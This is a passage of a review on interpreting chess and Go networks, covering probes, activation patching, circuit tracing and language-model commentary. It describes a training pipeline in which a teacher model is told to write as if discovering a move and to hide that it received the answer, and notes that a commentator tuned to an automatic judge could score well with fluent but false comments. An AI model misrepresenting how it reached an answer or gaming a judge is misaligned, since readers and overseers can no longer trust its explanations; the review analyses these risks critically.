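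In both networks, patterns on the board were easiest to read from the early layers, while words from the comments were easiest to predict from later layers. In ELF OpenGo, the scores for words fell again in the last few layers.

### Chess concepts that fade in deeper layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that human concepts became harder to read in a chess network's deeper layers. They studied the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays without search. Their labels came from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts sorted by theme. They used six themes, including control of the centre, knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is secure) and pawn advances on either side of the board.

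The best probes reached about 85% accuracy in layers 2 to 5, but by layer 15, accuracy on most concepts had fallen to between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network begins with concepts much like a person's and moves toward "alien" ones as it gets closer to choosing a move.

Lomasov and colleagues then tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns before the game starts, so that memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions from strong players' games, 40 for each concept. When the researchers applied probes trained on ordinary chess to these positions, the best method's score fell from 83.6% to 72.4% on knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% on control of the centre. They describe the overall fall as 10–20%, but the falls across their three types of probe and six concepts range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

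They take the fall as evidence that the network memorises patterns rather than understanding the principles behind them. But the fall could also come from the probes. A probe trained only on ordinary chess may have relied on features that accompany an outpost there but not in Chess960, even if the network represents outposts equally well in both. Probes trained and tested only on Chess960 did no better on average, but they had just 240 positions, each with more than a thousand activations. The study also reports no comparison with a random network, so it is unclear how much of the early 85% reflects the board description the network receives as input.

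The results differ from those in Go partly because the labels differ. Pawn advances and open files (columns without pawns) are arrangements of pieces, and Tomlin and colleagues also found arrangements on the board easiest to read early in the network. Go reviewers often write about what a move achieves, which a network has to work out before it can choose a move. The probes also read different activations. Two of Lomasov and colleagues' three methods used only the activations from which the network estimates the strength of its chosen move, and details of the pawn structure may no longer be needed in these activations late in the network. This can't fully explain the difference from Go, because their third method read the activations for the entire input and also got worse with depth.

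AlphaZero's concepts mostly levelled off after the middle layers rather than collapsing, so the three studies don't support a general rule that deep layers are hard to describe in human concepts. They do show that describing a network in words requires choosing the layer separately for each kind of concept.

### Concepts the network does not use

A successful probe can mislead in two ways, and each needs its own test. One is that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how to measure this with language models. They trained probes to label each word with its part of speech, and then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe on those. Nothing in the network could correspond to the random labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. The difference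 between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its result gave much less reason to think the network itself represents parts of speech. A chess version could give every arrangement of pawns a random label and test whether a probe learns the labels. The random labels should be as rare as the real concept, because otherwise the base-rate problem returns. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control of this kind, with random labels drawn to preserve the original success rate.

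Even a highly selective probe can detect information that has no effect on the network's output. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Playing Dumb* with Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. The rating is an input, so the network can imitate weak or strong players without any change to its parameters. The researchers gathered more than a million positions in which Maia-2 chooses a serious mistake at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones.

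Probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, averaged about 96% accuracy, and this barely changed with the rating setting. But at the settings where Maia-2 still chose the wrong move, 93.7% of its moves failed to deal with the relevant concept, for instance by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece. An explanation based on the probes would correctly mention the threat but would not be faithful to how the network chose its move.

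Rare concepts could also produce a high and steady average, so another experiment provides stronger evidence. Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's last layer, a weighted sum that turns activations into moves, separately for each of 71 concepts. With Maia-2 set to ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer had trained only on activations from the highest setting. The retrained layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts, so the gain did not come from a general improvement at chess. The activations at the low setting must already have contained the information needed for a better move, but Maia-2 made little use of it.

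Outside games, too, how well a probe can read a property may not show how much the network uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its predictions worsened. The decline did not correlate with how well probes had read the property. In networks that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer activations that affected the answer even though probes could read the count from them only weakly.

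### Editing the activations

An experimenter can test whether a network uses a concept by changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. Karvonen did this with the chess language models. The larger one was far from superhuman, scoring 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. But it had to keep track of the board to play legal moves, and the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal.

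Karvonen took a piece the model was about to move, say a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction p for "my pawn on c2" from the activations x:

x′ = x − αp

where α sets the strength of the edit. The written record of the game, which is the model's only input, stayed the same. If the model chooses moves using the board that the probe reads, it should now play as if the pawn were gone. In 5,000 tests, 92.0% of the edited model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% for the unedited model, which usually tried to move the missing piece. The edited model sometimes even moved another piece onto the square that the pawn still occupied in the real game. The edits were not perfectly clean, as the other pawns also became less distinct in the probe's picture of the board.

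The same technique worked for player skill, which the model had learned to estimate because it helps predict moves. In games that began with 20 random moves, the larger model scored only 16.7% against Stockfish's weakest setting, and a probe classified the players as weak in 99.4% of such games. Adding a direction for high skill raised the score to 43.2%. The model had apparently been imitating weak players, as Maia-2 can be set to do.

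When an edit has no effect, the probe may simply have the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens. They analyse ridge regression, which charges for the squares of the weights and not for their absolute sizes as the AlphaZero probes did. If one describes the activations by directions that vary independently of each other, the weight on each is

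w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the concept, σ² is its own variance, n is the number of examples and λ is again the size of the charge. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a covariance of 5, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. With λ = 0, the first gets a weight of 0.05 and the second a weight of 10. With λ/n = 1, the first stays at about 0.05, while the second drops to 0.001. Without the charge, the probe points almost entirely along a direction that hardly varies and that the network may not use at all.

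Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model in which earlier work had found a direction that affects its answers about people's birth years. They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed accordingly. The probe trained with no penalty predicted birth years best, but editing with it left the error at 13.7, the same as with no edit. A probe with a well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1. They recommend choosing the penalty's strength, λ, by how well such edits work, whereas McGrath and colleagues, like most researchers, chose it by how well the probe predicts.

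Edits are harder to judge for strategic concepts, because no rule specifies which move should follow when an edit makes a network represent its king as unsafe. Experimenters can instead look for positions where using the concept calls for a particular move. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) combines such tests with probes of an AlphaZero program that plays Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. The concepts tested include the bridge, a link between two stones that the opponent cannot cut with a single move.

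Jiao and colleagues measured how often Maia-2 chose the best move. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the network's activations into many separate features, then strengthened those most closely associated with the relevant concept. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened random features. This is evidence that the features can influence the move, though the effect was much smaller than that of retraining the last layer.

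Programs that write chess commentary can use probed concepts, but they should explain an engine's move only with concepts that pass tests like these. All 172 concepts in the Maia-2 study depend only on the current board, so a program can label them without looking ahead. Jiao and colleagues name plans over several moves as a next step, which would require more than such labels. Judging whether a Go group is alive would too, because the answer depends on what both players can do next.

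## Testing whether the network works out future moves

A chess teacher usually explains a move by what comes next: you sacrifice the knight, a pawn has to capture it, and then your rook gives checkmate. An engine that searches has such sequences in its tree, but a network that plays without searching processes only the current position. It might choose the knight move because similar-looking sacrifices tend to work, or because it has computed the rook's later move. In the first case, it contains no sequence to report, and "the rook then mates" would not be a faithful explanation of its choice.

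### Copying activations between positions

Activation patching copies activations from one position into the network's computation for another, to test whether the network uses a future move and not just whether a probe can read it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues applied it to Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The Leela network they studied is a transformer, in which components called attention heads carry information between squares. Its final score for a move depends only on the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves in the activations for those moves' squares.

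In their main example, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6 with check. Black has to take it with a pawn, and a white rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives mate. Patching this position takes four steps:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Make a corrupted copy of the position with one small change, here on h6, that spoils the knight move. Run the network on the copy and save its activations.
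3. Run the original position again, but at one layer overwrite the numbers for one square, say h4, with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and measure how far the probability of the knight move falls.

A large fall means that the numbers for h4 at that layer held information about the original position that the network needed. Testing all 64 squares at all 15 layers takes 960 such runs for one position. Jenner and colleagues measure the fall in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. For example, a fall of 1.88 takes a move from 50%, where the log odds are 0, to 13%.

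The corrupted copy should spoil the knight move for a subtle reason. If the reason were obvious, such as a new pawn attacking g6, patching would mostly show how the network handles obvious threats. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small changes for a typical position. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the best move below 10% while hardly affecting a much weaker network, and used the one that affected the weaker network least.

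### The player's next move but one

Jenner and colleagues also used the weaker network to choose the positions. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line, and discarded every puzzle in which the weaker network gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%, or Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. They count each side's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the player's own next move, like the rook move to h4.

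Patching had the largest effect on the changed square in the early layers and on the landing square of the first move in the late layers. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move stood out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, compared with 0.55 for the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle.

One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's landing square. Jenner and colleagues set the single number that controls this transfer, one of about 1.5 million such numbers, to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. They also found heads that follow the movements of particular pieces. When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying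 information away from the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. The network apparently uses these heads to work out what the piece would do after reaching that square.

Finally, a probe that started from the first move's landing square identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters. Together, the three results are strong evidence that Leela computes a future move and uses it in these puzzles, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary games. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

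*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move also affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Probes could also read the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect of its own.

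Cruz also tested whether the network compares alternative lines, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves similar probabilities. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the two lines compete. Cruz could not tell whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that do not reach the output

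A network can also compute a winning line and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* using the logit lens, which applies the network's output stage to an earlier layer's activations to show which move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved, using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues.

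The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern, and probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play. They edited the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edited network solved 519 that the original had missed but failed 129 that the original had solved, so the preference does help in some puzzles.

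A system that turned these activations into words could give a correct mating line as the reason for a move that abandons the mate. The threats that Maia-2 detected but did not act on could lead to similarly misleading explanations.

### Tracing a move through the whole network

Patching shows which squares matter but not what the numbers on them mean. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to determine both for BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. In each layer, they trained simpler substitutes for the attention heads, which move information between squares, and for the feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. Each substitute describes the original part's output on a square as a sum of 30 active features out of a possible 16,384. To trace a move, they removed active features one at a time and kept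 the 200 whose removal most changed the move's probability. They then tested which of these features affected which later ones and drew the result as a graph.

In their main case, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture on g7. The graph for the queen move includes features that carry the support of White's bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking that transfer lowered the queen move to 23.4%. Another feature, which marks squares that a black rook defends, was not active on h7. When the researchers copied it there, as if the rook defended the pawn, the queen move fell to 9.3%.

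The hesitation came from White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate and which a commentator would be unlikely to consider. Removing the feature for this pawn raised the queen move's probability to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the pawn made White's position look secure and so favoured a cautious choice. The pawn clearly had an influence, but their explanation is less certain, because editing the features that supposedly carry that influence changed the moves' probabilities by only about two to four percentage points.

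They also traced a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook move to h4, the same moves as in the earlier example. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and a late feature carried this information back to g6. This result, which comes from a different method and network, supports the patching results.

Across many positions, the graphs for BT4's top two moves shared only about 7% of their most important features. A student who asks why the engine ranks one move above another may therefore need a largely separate set of reasons for each move.

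The tracing is incomplete. In some layers the substitutes miss up to about 40% of the variation in the original output, and some features have no clear meaning. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one kind of situation. Features from the feed-forward parts averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the network's own units. But language models could not label the features reliably, so turning a graph into an explanation still requires a person who knows chess.

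### One token per square, and the knight fork

These methods depend on activations that belong to particular squares. Transformers process their input as a series of tokens, which in a language model are words or parts of words. In Maia-2, each token contains information from the whole board. Chessformer, which Monroe and colleagues introduced, has one token for each square, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) identifies BT4 as a network of this type. The design doesn't appear to weaken play. Without search, a Chessformer network was rated 75 points above the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues.

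Monroe and colleagues extracted 8,192 features from Maia-3, a Chessformer network that predicts human moves. Many features correspond to tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, and they are most active on the squares involved. Other features seemed meaningless when the researchers looked only at the positions that activated them, but became clear once they saw on which squares the features were active. The researchers call these results preliminary. The examples show where a feature is active, but not whether it affects the predicted move.

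A series of blog posts about the smallest Maia-3 network shows how easily a researcher can mislabel one of its parts. In *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman (2026) used the logit lens to find the depth at which a knight fork of king and queen becomes readable. In about 92% of cases, the forking move's score first jumped after the attention part of the sixth of eight layers. This happened for only 18% of second-best moves. When Litman deleted the queen, so that the knight only gave check, the figure was about 70%, and when he moved the king, so that the knight attacked only the queen, it was 32%. One attention head in that layer looked like a fork detector, because removing it meant the fork was no longer the top move in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head.

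But all those forks were knight moves. In *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026), Litman removed the same head in 250 positions where a pawn forked the king and queen, and the pawn move's score barely changed. He then sorted other knight moves by quality. Without the head, good moves scored lower and bad ones higher. Bad moves that attacked nothing rose the most, by 0.78. Litman now describes the head as an auditor of knight moves that mainly suppresses pointless ones. "Mainly" is debatable, since removing the head changed the scores of knight forks most, by nearly 3 points. Still, a program that announced a fork whenever this head was active would often be wrong.

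### Long lines, quiet moves and search

Puzzles suit these experiments because each has one correct continuation. The researcher therefore knows which future square to patch and which move a probe should find. In a quiet position, several continuations may be about equally good, and a move may be meant to improve the pawn structure 20 moves later, so no third move stands out as the one to test.

Nobody has yet traced a long-term strategic plan in this way. Lin and colleagues come closest with a knight move to e5 that sacrifices material without forcing an immediate win. BT4 gives the move 42.7%, and a player rated above 2100 might well miss it. The graph includes an open column for a rook, a possible queen check and the development of a bishop, but not the way White's knights work together. The example covers a single position, and the move is still a sacrifice rather than a long-term plan.

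The network's accuracy without search also falls as lines get longer. Lin and colleagues tested BT4 on Lichess puzzles that end in checkmate:

| Mate in | Puzzles solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.6% |
| 2 moves | 97.0% |
| 3 moves | 89.0% |
| 4 moves | 77.6% |
| 5 moves | 70.7% |

Search can find moves that the network misses. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its playouts went to the correct move. But the network's activations for the starting position are the same before and after a search, because they depend only on the position and the network's parameters, which search doesn't change.

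A language model that receives only the activations for the current position could therefore describe the network's initial assessment, perhaps including a move or two of the expected line. To explain why the search overturned the network's choice, the model also needs the search tree or the activations for the later positions that changed the result.

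## Writing explanations from the engine's moves and scores

The simplest way to get an explanation in words is to have a language model write one from the engine's output. This works with any engine and requires no access to the network's activations. But the language model has to supply whatever the output leaves out, so the explanation depends heavily on what the model is given.

### Choosing what to pass on

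| Passed to the language model | What it adds | What the language model must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | A good move to recommend | Every reason for it |
| Scores before and after a move | Whether the move helped or hurt, and by how much | What made the difference |
| Principal variation | The play that the engine expects from both sides | Why each move is necessary, and what happens after other replies |
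| Names of concepts, such as king safety | Topics that probably matter in the position | Which pieces and squares are involved, and how |

*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of help on 1,000 puzzles with a checkmate in one move. OpenAI's GPT-4o found the mate in 56.4% of the puzzles on its own, in 73.6% with a hint that a mate in one existed, and in 98.2% when the prompt contained the engine's best move. The smaller GPT-4o-mini found 1.4% on its own, 3.1% with the hint, and 98.8% with the engine's move. A model that almost never finds a checkmate can therefore recommend the right move nearly every time by copying it, which doesn't show that it can explain the move. The hint, which works like a named concept, helped much only for the model that could already find many of the mates.

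### Learning from a chess forum

Early systems learned to write from human comments. In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) collected about 298,000 pairs of moves and comments from 11,578 games on GameKnot, a site where members annotate their own games. They sorted the sentences into six types, and some sentences belong to more than one.

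| Type of comment | What it covers | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the move does, such as attacking the queen | 31.4% |
| Quality | How good the move is | 8.0% |
| Comparison | Other moves the player could have made | 3.7% |
| Planning | The reason for the move and what should follow | 31.2% |
| Context | Who is winning, and how the game has gone | 12.6% |
| General | Players, tournaments, jokes and general advice | 29.9% |

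Jhamtani and colleagues trained models only on the first three types, because they expected the others to vary too much for a model to learn. This left out planning, the type closest to an explanation.

Their model received facts about the move, the threats to and from the moved piece, and Stockfish's scores before and after. Chess-literate annotators then judged descriptions of 100 moves. With facts about the move alone, 42.3% of the model's descriptions were correct. Adding threats raised this to 64.8%, and adding Stockfish's scores raised it only slightly, to 67.6%. Only 70.4% of the forum members' own comments were judged correct, partly because they often discussed things other than the move. Fixed templates did best, at 91.5%, because they state only what a program can read off the board. However, they are repetitive.

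Zang, Yu and Wan (2019), in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, extended the task to planning and context. They trained their own neural engine on 36 million moves by players rated at least 2000 and on games against itself, then continued training it jointly with the text generator. For comments on a move's quality, the generator receives the change in winning chances; for comparisons, the engine's preferred move; and for plans, a continuation in which the engine plays both sides. The generator also receives the engine's internal representation of the board, so it uses more than the engine's moves and scores.

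Human judges rated the comments from 1 to 5. The version that handled all five types scored 3.91 for accuracy and 3.51 for insight, about the same as the forum's comments (3.88 and 3.58). Templates scored 4.03 for accuracy but only 3.02 for insight. Zang and colleagues also compared two versions of their engine. In 100 games between them, the stronger version won 44 and lost one. The stronger version's comments scored slightly higher on both measures, which somewhat supports their idea that a better player makes a better commentator.

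Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, returned to a separate engine. They trained a language model called BART on 373,919 comments from the same forum. Other models first labelled each comment with tags, including its type, its verdict on the move (from "excellent" to "blunder") and any moves it suggested. BART learned to write comments that fit both the position and the tags. For a new game, the user chooses the type of comment, and Leela supplies the suggested move and the verdict. The verdict depends on the difference

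P(best move) − P(move played)

where P is Leela's estimate of the chance of winning after the move. If the best move gives a 60% chance and the move played gives 45%, the difference is 0.15, which a fixed scale converts into a verdict. Comments by weak players can therefore teach the model how to phrase a verdict, while the verdict itself comes from a much stronger player.

Crowdworkers who had passed a short chess test preferred these comments to those of Jhamtani and colleagues' model in 72% to 75% of comparisons. BART itself may account for much of this preference. The full system won 59% of comparisons for descriptions, 55% for quality and 54% for comparisons of moves against a BART model that received the position but no tags. Each figure comes from 100 short sequences of moves, so the last two could easily be due to chance. These results may also understate the tags' value, because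 crowdworkers sometimes rejected an accurate comment when they disagreed with Leela.

Leela's tags determine the verdict and the suggested move, but the model still writes the rest of the sentence as people on the forum would. In one game, White moved the queen from d1 to d2, and the model wrote that the queen was moving out of the line of fire, although nothing was attacking it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model learned this explanation from other games, since players often make the same move when a bishop on g4 pins a knight in front of the queen.

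Cleaning the comments solves only part of the problem. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* describes a 2026 collection of about 25,000 annotated examples from chess books and websites. Filters removed poor examples, including any that praised a move the engine rated a blunder, and only 10,000 remained. But an annotator can agree with the engine that a move is good for a different reason. A model trained on that comment learns how a person would explain the move, which may not match what the engine calculated.

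### Naming the concepts that a move affects

Kim and colleagues prompted GPT-4o without training it further, and tried to tell it which ideas a move involved. They call their method Concept-guided Chess Commentary. It begins with linear probes like those used on AlphaZero:

1. Stockfish 8 scores 200,000 positions from Lichess on each of 21 concepts, such as mobility, king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop).
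2. For each concept, the researchers keep the 10,000 positions with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
3. They run Leela on these positions and train a linear classifier, with weights w, to separate the two groups using the activations just before the policy and value outputs.
4. To explain a move, they compute the activations z before and after it, and rank the concepts by how much their scores change:

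change = w · z(after) − w · z(before)

The prompt contains the position, the move, the engine's evaluation, the names of the highest-ranked concepts, sample comments and an instruction to reason step by step. It also lists every attack on an enemy piece, to discourage the model from mentioning pieces that aren't there. Leela's activations help choose the concepts, but GPT-4o receives only text.

The classifiers averaged 91% accuracy, ranging from 74% for White's queens to 100% for space. The training examples leave out the middle 90% of positions, so high accuracy on clear cases doesn't guarantee a good ranking in an ordinary position, where a move may change several concepts a little. The ranking also measures what a move changes rather than why Leela chose it, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether their concepts influence Leela's moves.

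In one example, Black moves the queen to d3. GPT-4o alone wrongly wrote that the move avoided exchanges. With the engine's evaluation, it wrote, also wrongly, that the queen threatened to take a rook with check. The ranking then supplied "pawns", "Black's passed pawns" and "White's king safety", and GPT-4o correctly wrote that the queen supports a passed pawn on c3.

Five players with an average Chess.com rating of 1776 judged comments on 50 moves from five sources. The scores run from 0 to 1.

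| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
| Jhamtani and colleagues' model | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

The engine's evaluation alone improved correctness by 0.07, and the concepts added another 0.17. The older model was just as correct, but it wrote a third as much and so had fewer chances to be wrong.

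The improvement came from fewer simple mistakes. The rate of illegal moves and nonexistent pieces fell from 46% for GPT-4o alone to 20% with concepts, and tactical errors fell from 46% to 26%. Errors about long-term advantages stayed at 28%, and wrong evaluations of the move or position rose from 32% to 34%. It is odd that wrong evaluations did not become rarer when the prompt included the engine's evaluation. GPT-4o may have misused the number, or the players may sometimes have disagreed with the engine, as Lee and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

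### GCC-Eval

Human judging is slow, so Kim and colleagues also developed an automatic measure, GCC-Eval. Earlier studies had used BLEU, which counts how many words and phrases a comment shares with a human one. This penalises a good comment that discusses a different feature of the position. GCC-Eval instead asks a GPT model to rate a comment from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. For relevance and completeness, the prompt includes the engine's evaluation, its expected reply and its best moves. The final score is an average weighted by the probability p that the judge assigns to each rating:

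score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.4 to a rating of 5, the score is 4.4.

GCC-Eval matched the players' ratings clearly better than BLEU did. Its correlations with those ratings ranged from 0.40 for relevance to 0.56 for completeness, while BLEU's were all slightly negative. Both GCC-Eval and the players ranked the comments written with concepts highest on all four qualities.

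But GCC-Eval doesn't rate correctness. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored the relevance of GPT-4o's comments, written without an engine, at 0.79 and that of the forum's comments at 0.51. The players rated the two sets about equally relevant and GPT-4o's much less correct. The judge may also give higher scores to text written in the style of similar models. Kim and colleagues suggest using GCC-Eval as a training objective, but a model trained that way could get high scores for comments that are relevant and fluent but false.

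### Master distillation

These commentators need engine output for every new position. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained C1, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, to find a move and explain it without the engine. They used the engine only to prepare the training data.

In master distillation, the "master" is Stockfish, which solves a Lichess puzzle and provides the principal variation. The teacher is a large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which receives the position, the solution, the principal variation, the puzzle's difficulty and its themes, such as "fork". It then writes four to ten sentences that lead from the position of the pieces to the solution. The prompt requires it to write as if it were discovering the move, and forbids any mention of engine scores or of having received the answer.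 Tang and colleagues call this feigned discovery. C1 receives the position and the legal moves, but not the other information given to Gemini.

C1 began as a general model, Qwen3-4B, that could solve almost no puzzles. It first learned to reproduce 39,609 of the teacher's explanations. It then attempted another 39,585 puzzles by itself, with a reward of 1 if its final move matched Stockfish's and 0 if it didn't. The second stage works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because there is nothing to reinforce when every attempt earns the same reward.

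C1 found the correct first move in 40.9% of 900 test puzzles after the first stage and 48.1% after the second. The teacher scored 40.8% without hints, and GPT-5, a much larger general model from 2025, scored 76.7%. C1 used an average of 178 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 12,200 for GPT-5.

In tests with 8,000 training explanations, the standard version reached about 20%, compared with 16.3% without feigned discovery and 17.3% without the themes. Giving the teacher several of Stockfish's candidate lines lowered the result to 17.6%, which Tang and colleagues attribute to added noise. But someone who asks why one move is better than another needs those lines, so the best training data for solving puzzles may not be the best for explaining moves.

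The abstract describes C1's explanations as faithful, but the experiments measure only its moves. The teacher writes a justification after the fact, in text made to look like a search for the answer. The principal variation shows what happens after the best reply, but the teacher has to work out why other replies fail, and it probably couldn't have solved many of the training puzzles unaided. The second stage doesn't correct bad reasoning, because even an invented argument gets the full reward if it ends in the right move. That stage raised accuracy on beginner puzzles from 51% to 65%, but accuracy on expert puzzles fell from 26% to 22%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning may not capture the real logic of the harder puzzles.

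### A model that scores higher without explaining anything

Ethan Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested how much language a puzzle score requires. He trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, on 13.4 million positions paired with nothing but the best move. KinGPT cannot write a sentence, yet it found the first move in 70.3% of puzzles from the 20 themes on which C1 had scored 53.6%. (C1's overall figure of 48.1% includes a second set of puzzles, sorted by difficulty.)

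The two models were tested on different puzzles, because C1's test set was unavailable, and KinGPT also got credit for alternative checkmates. More importantly, KinGPT trained on about 170 times as many puzzles as C1. Written reasoning may have helped C1 learn from far fewer examples, so the comparison doesn't show that it is useless. Ethan Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models. For C1 this is plausible but unproven, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways. The result shows that a high puzzle score is no evidence of a good explanation.

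Scores can also depend heavily on the test. ChessGPT is a language model trained on games and chess writing. Its developers report that telling it that a forced mate existed raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%. On Ethan Tang's puzzles, the same kind of hint raised it only from 27.9% to 30.5%.

He favours using the engine to check the model's answers as it gives them. RedPajama, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, chose a correct move in 1.2% of positions from mating puzzles. It reached 21.2% with up to ten attempts and feedback from Stockfish after each error, but only 2.0% with ten attempts and no feedback. This feedback covers only the move. Ethan Tang proposes checking the reasoning too, for example by having the model write out the position after each move of a variation so that a program can compare it with the real one. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain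 Their Moves* (2026) describes a newer system that is judged partly on whether its variations are free of mistakes, with C1 as one of the comparisons.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A game in Lee and colleagues' appendix shows how a comment can combine correct engine output with invented tactics. Each side has a queen, two rooks and two bishops, and Black is a pawn ahead. White's queen is on d3, and Black has a queen on c7 and bishops on c8 and f4. Black has just pushed a pawn from f7 to f5. Leela's tags mark the push as a mistake and suggest moving the c8 bishop to d7 instead. The model wrote one comment on the quality of the move and another comparing it with the alternative.

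| Claim in the comments | Where it came from | What the board shows |
|---|---|---|
| The pawn move is a big mistake | Leela's tag | Leela agrees |
| The queen now comes to h4 | The language model | Neither queen can reach h4 in one move |
| Black puts a bishop "back at g6" | The language model | No black bishop has been there, and the only one that could get there needs at least three moves |
| Moving the bishop to d7 was better | Leela's tag | Leela agrees |
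| The bishop move would prevent a quick checkmate | The language model | There is no quick checkmate |

The explanation's verdict and suggested move are correct, but every reason it gives is false. A reader who checked the verdict and the move with an engine might then trust the rest.

Other comments are true but too general to explain anything. One of Kim and colleagues' sample prompts contains a comment that praises a bishop check in an endgame for forcing the king to move, gaining time and improving the bishop's position. Much the same could be said of many checks. The engine rated a knight move that gives no check about as highly, so these benefits can't be what makes Black's position good. A useful comment would identify what the two moves have in common, or explain what Black does after the king moves.

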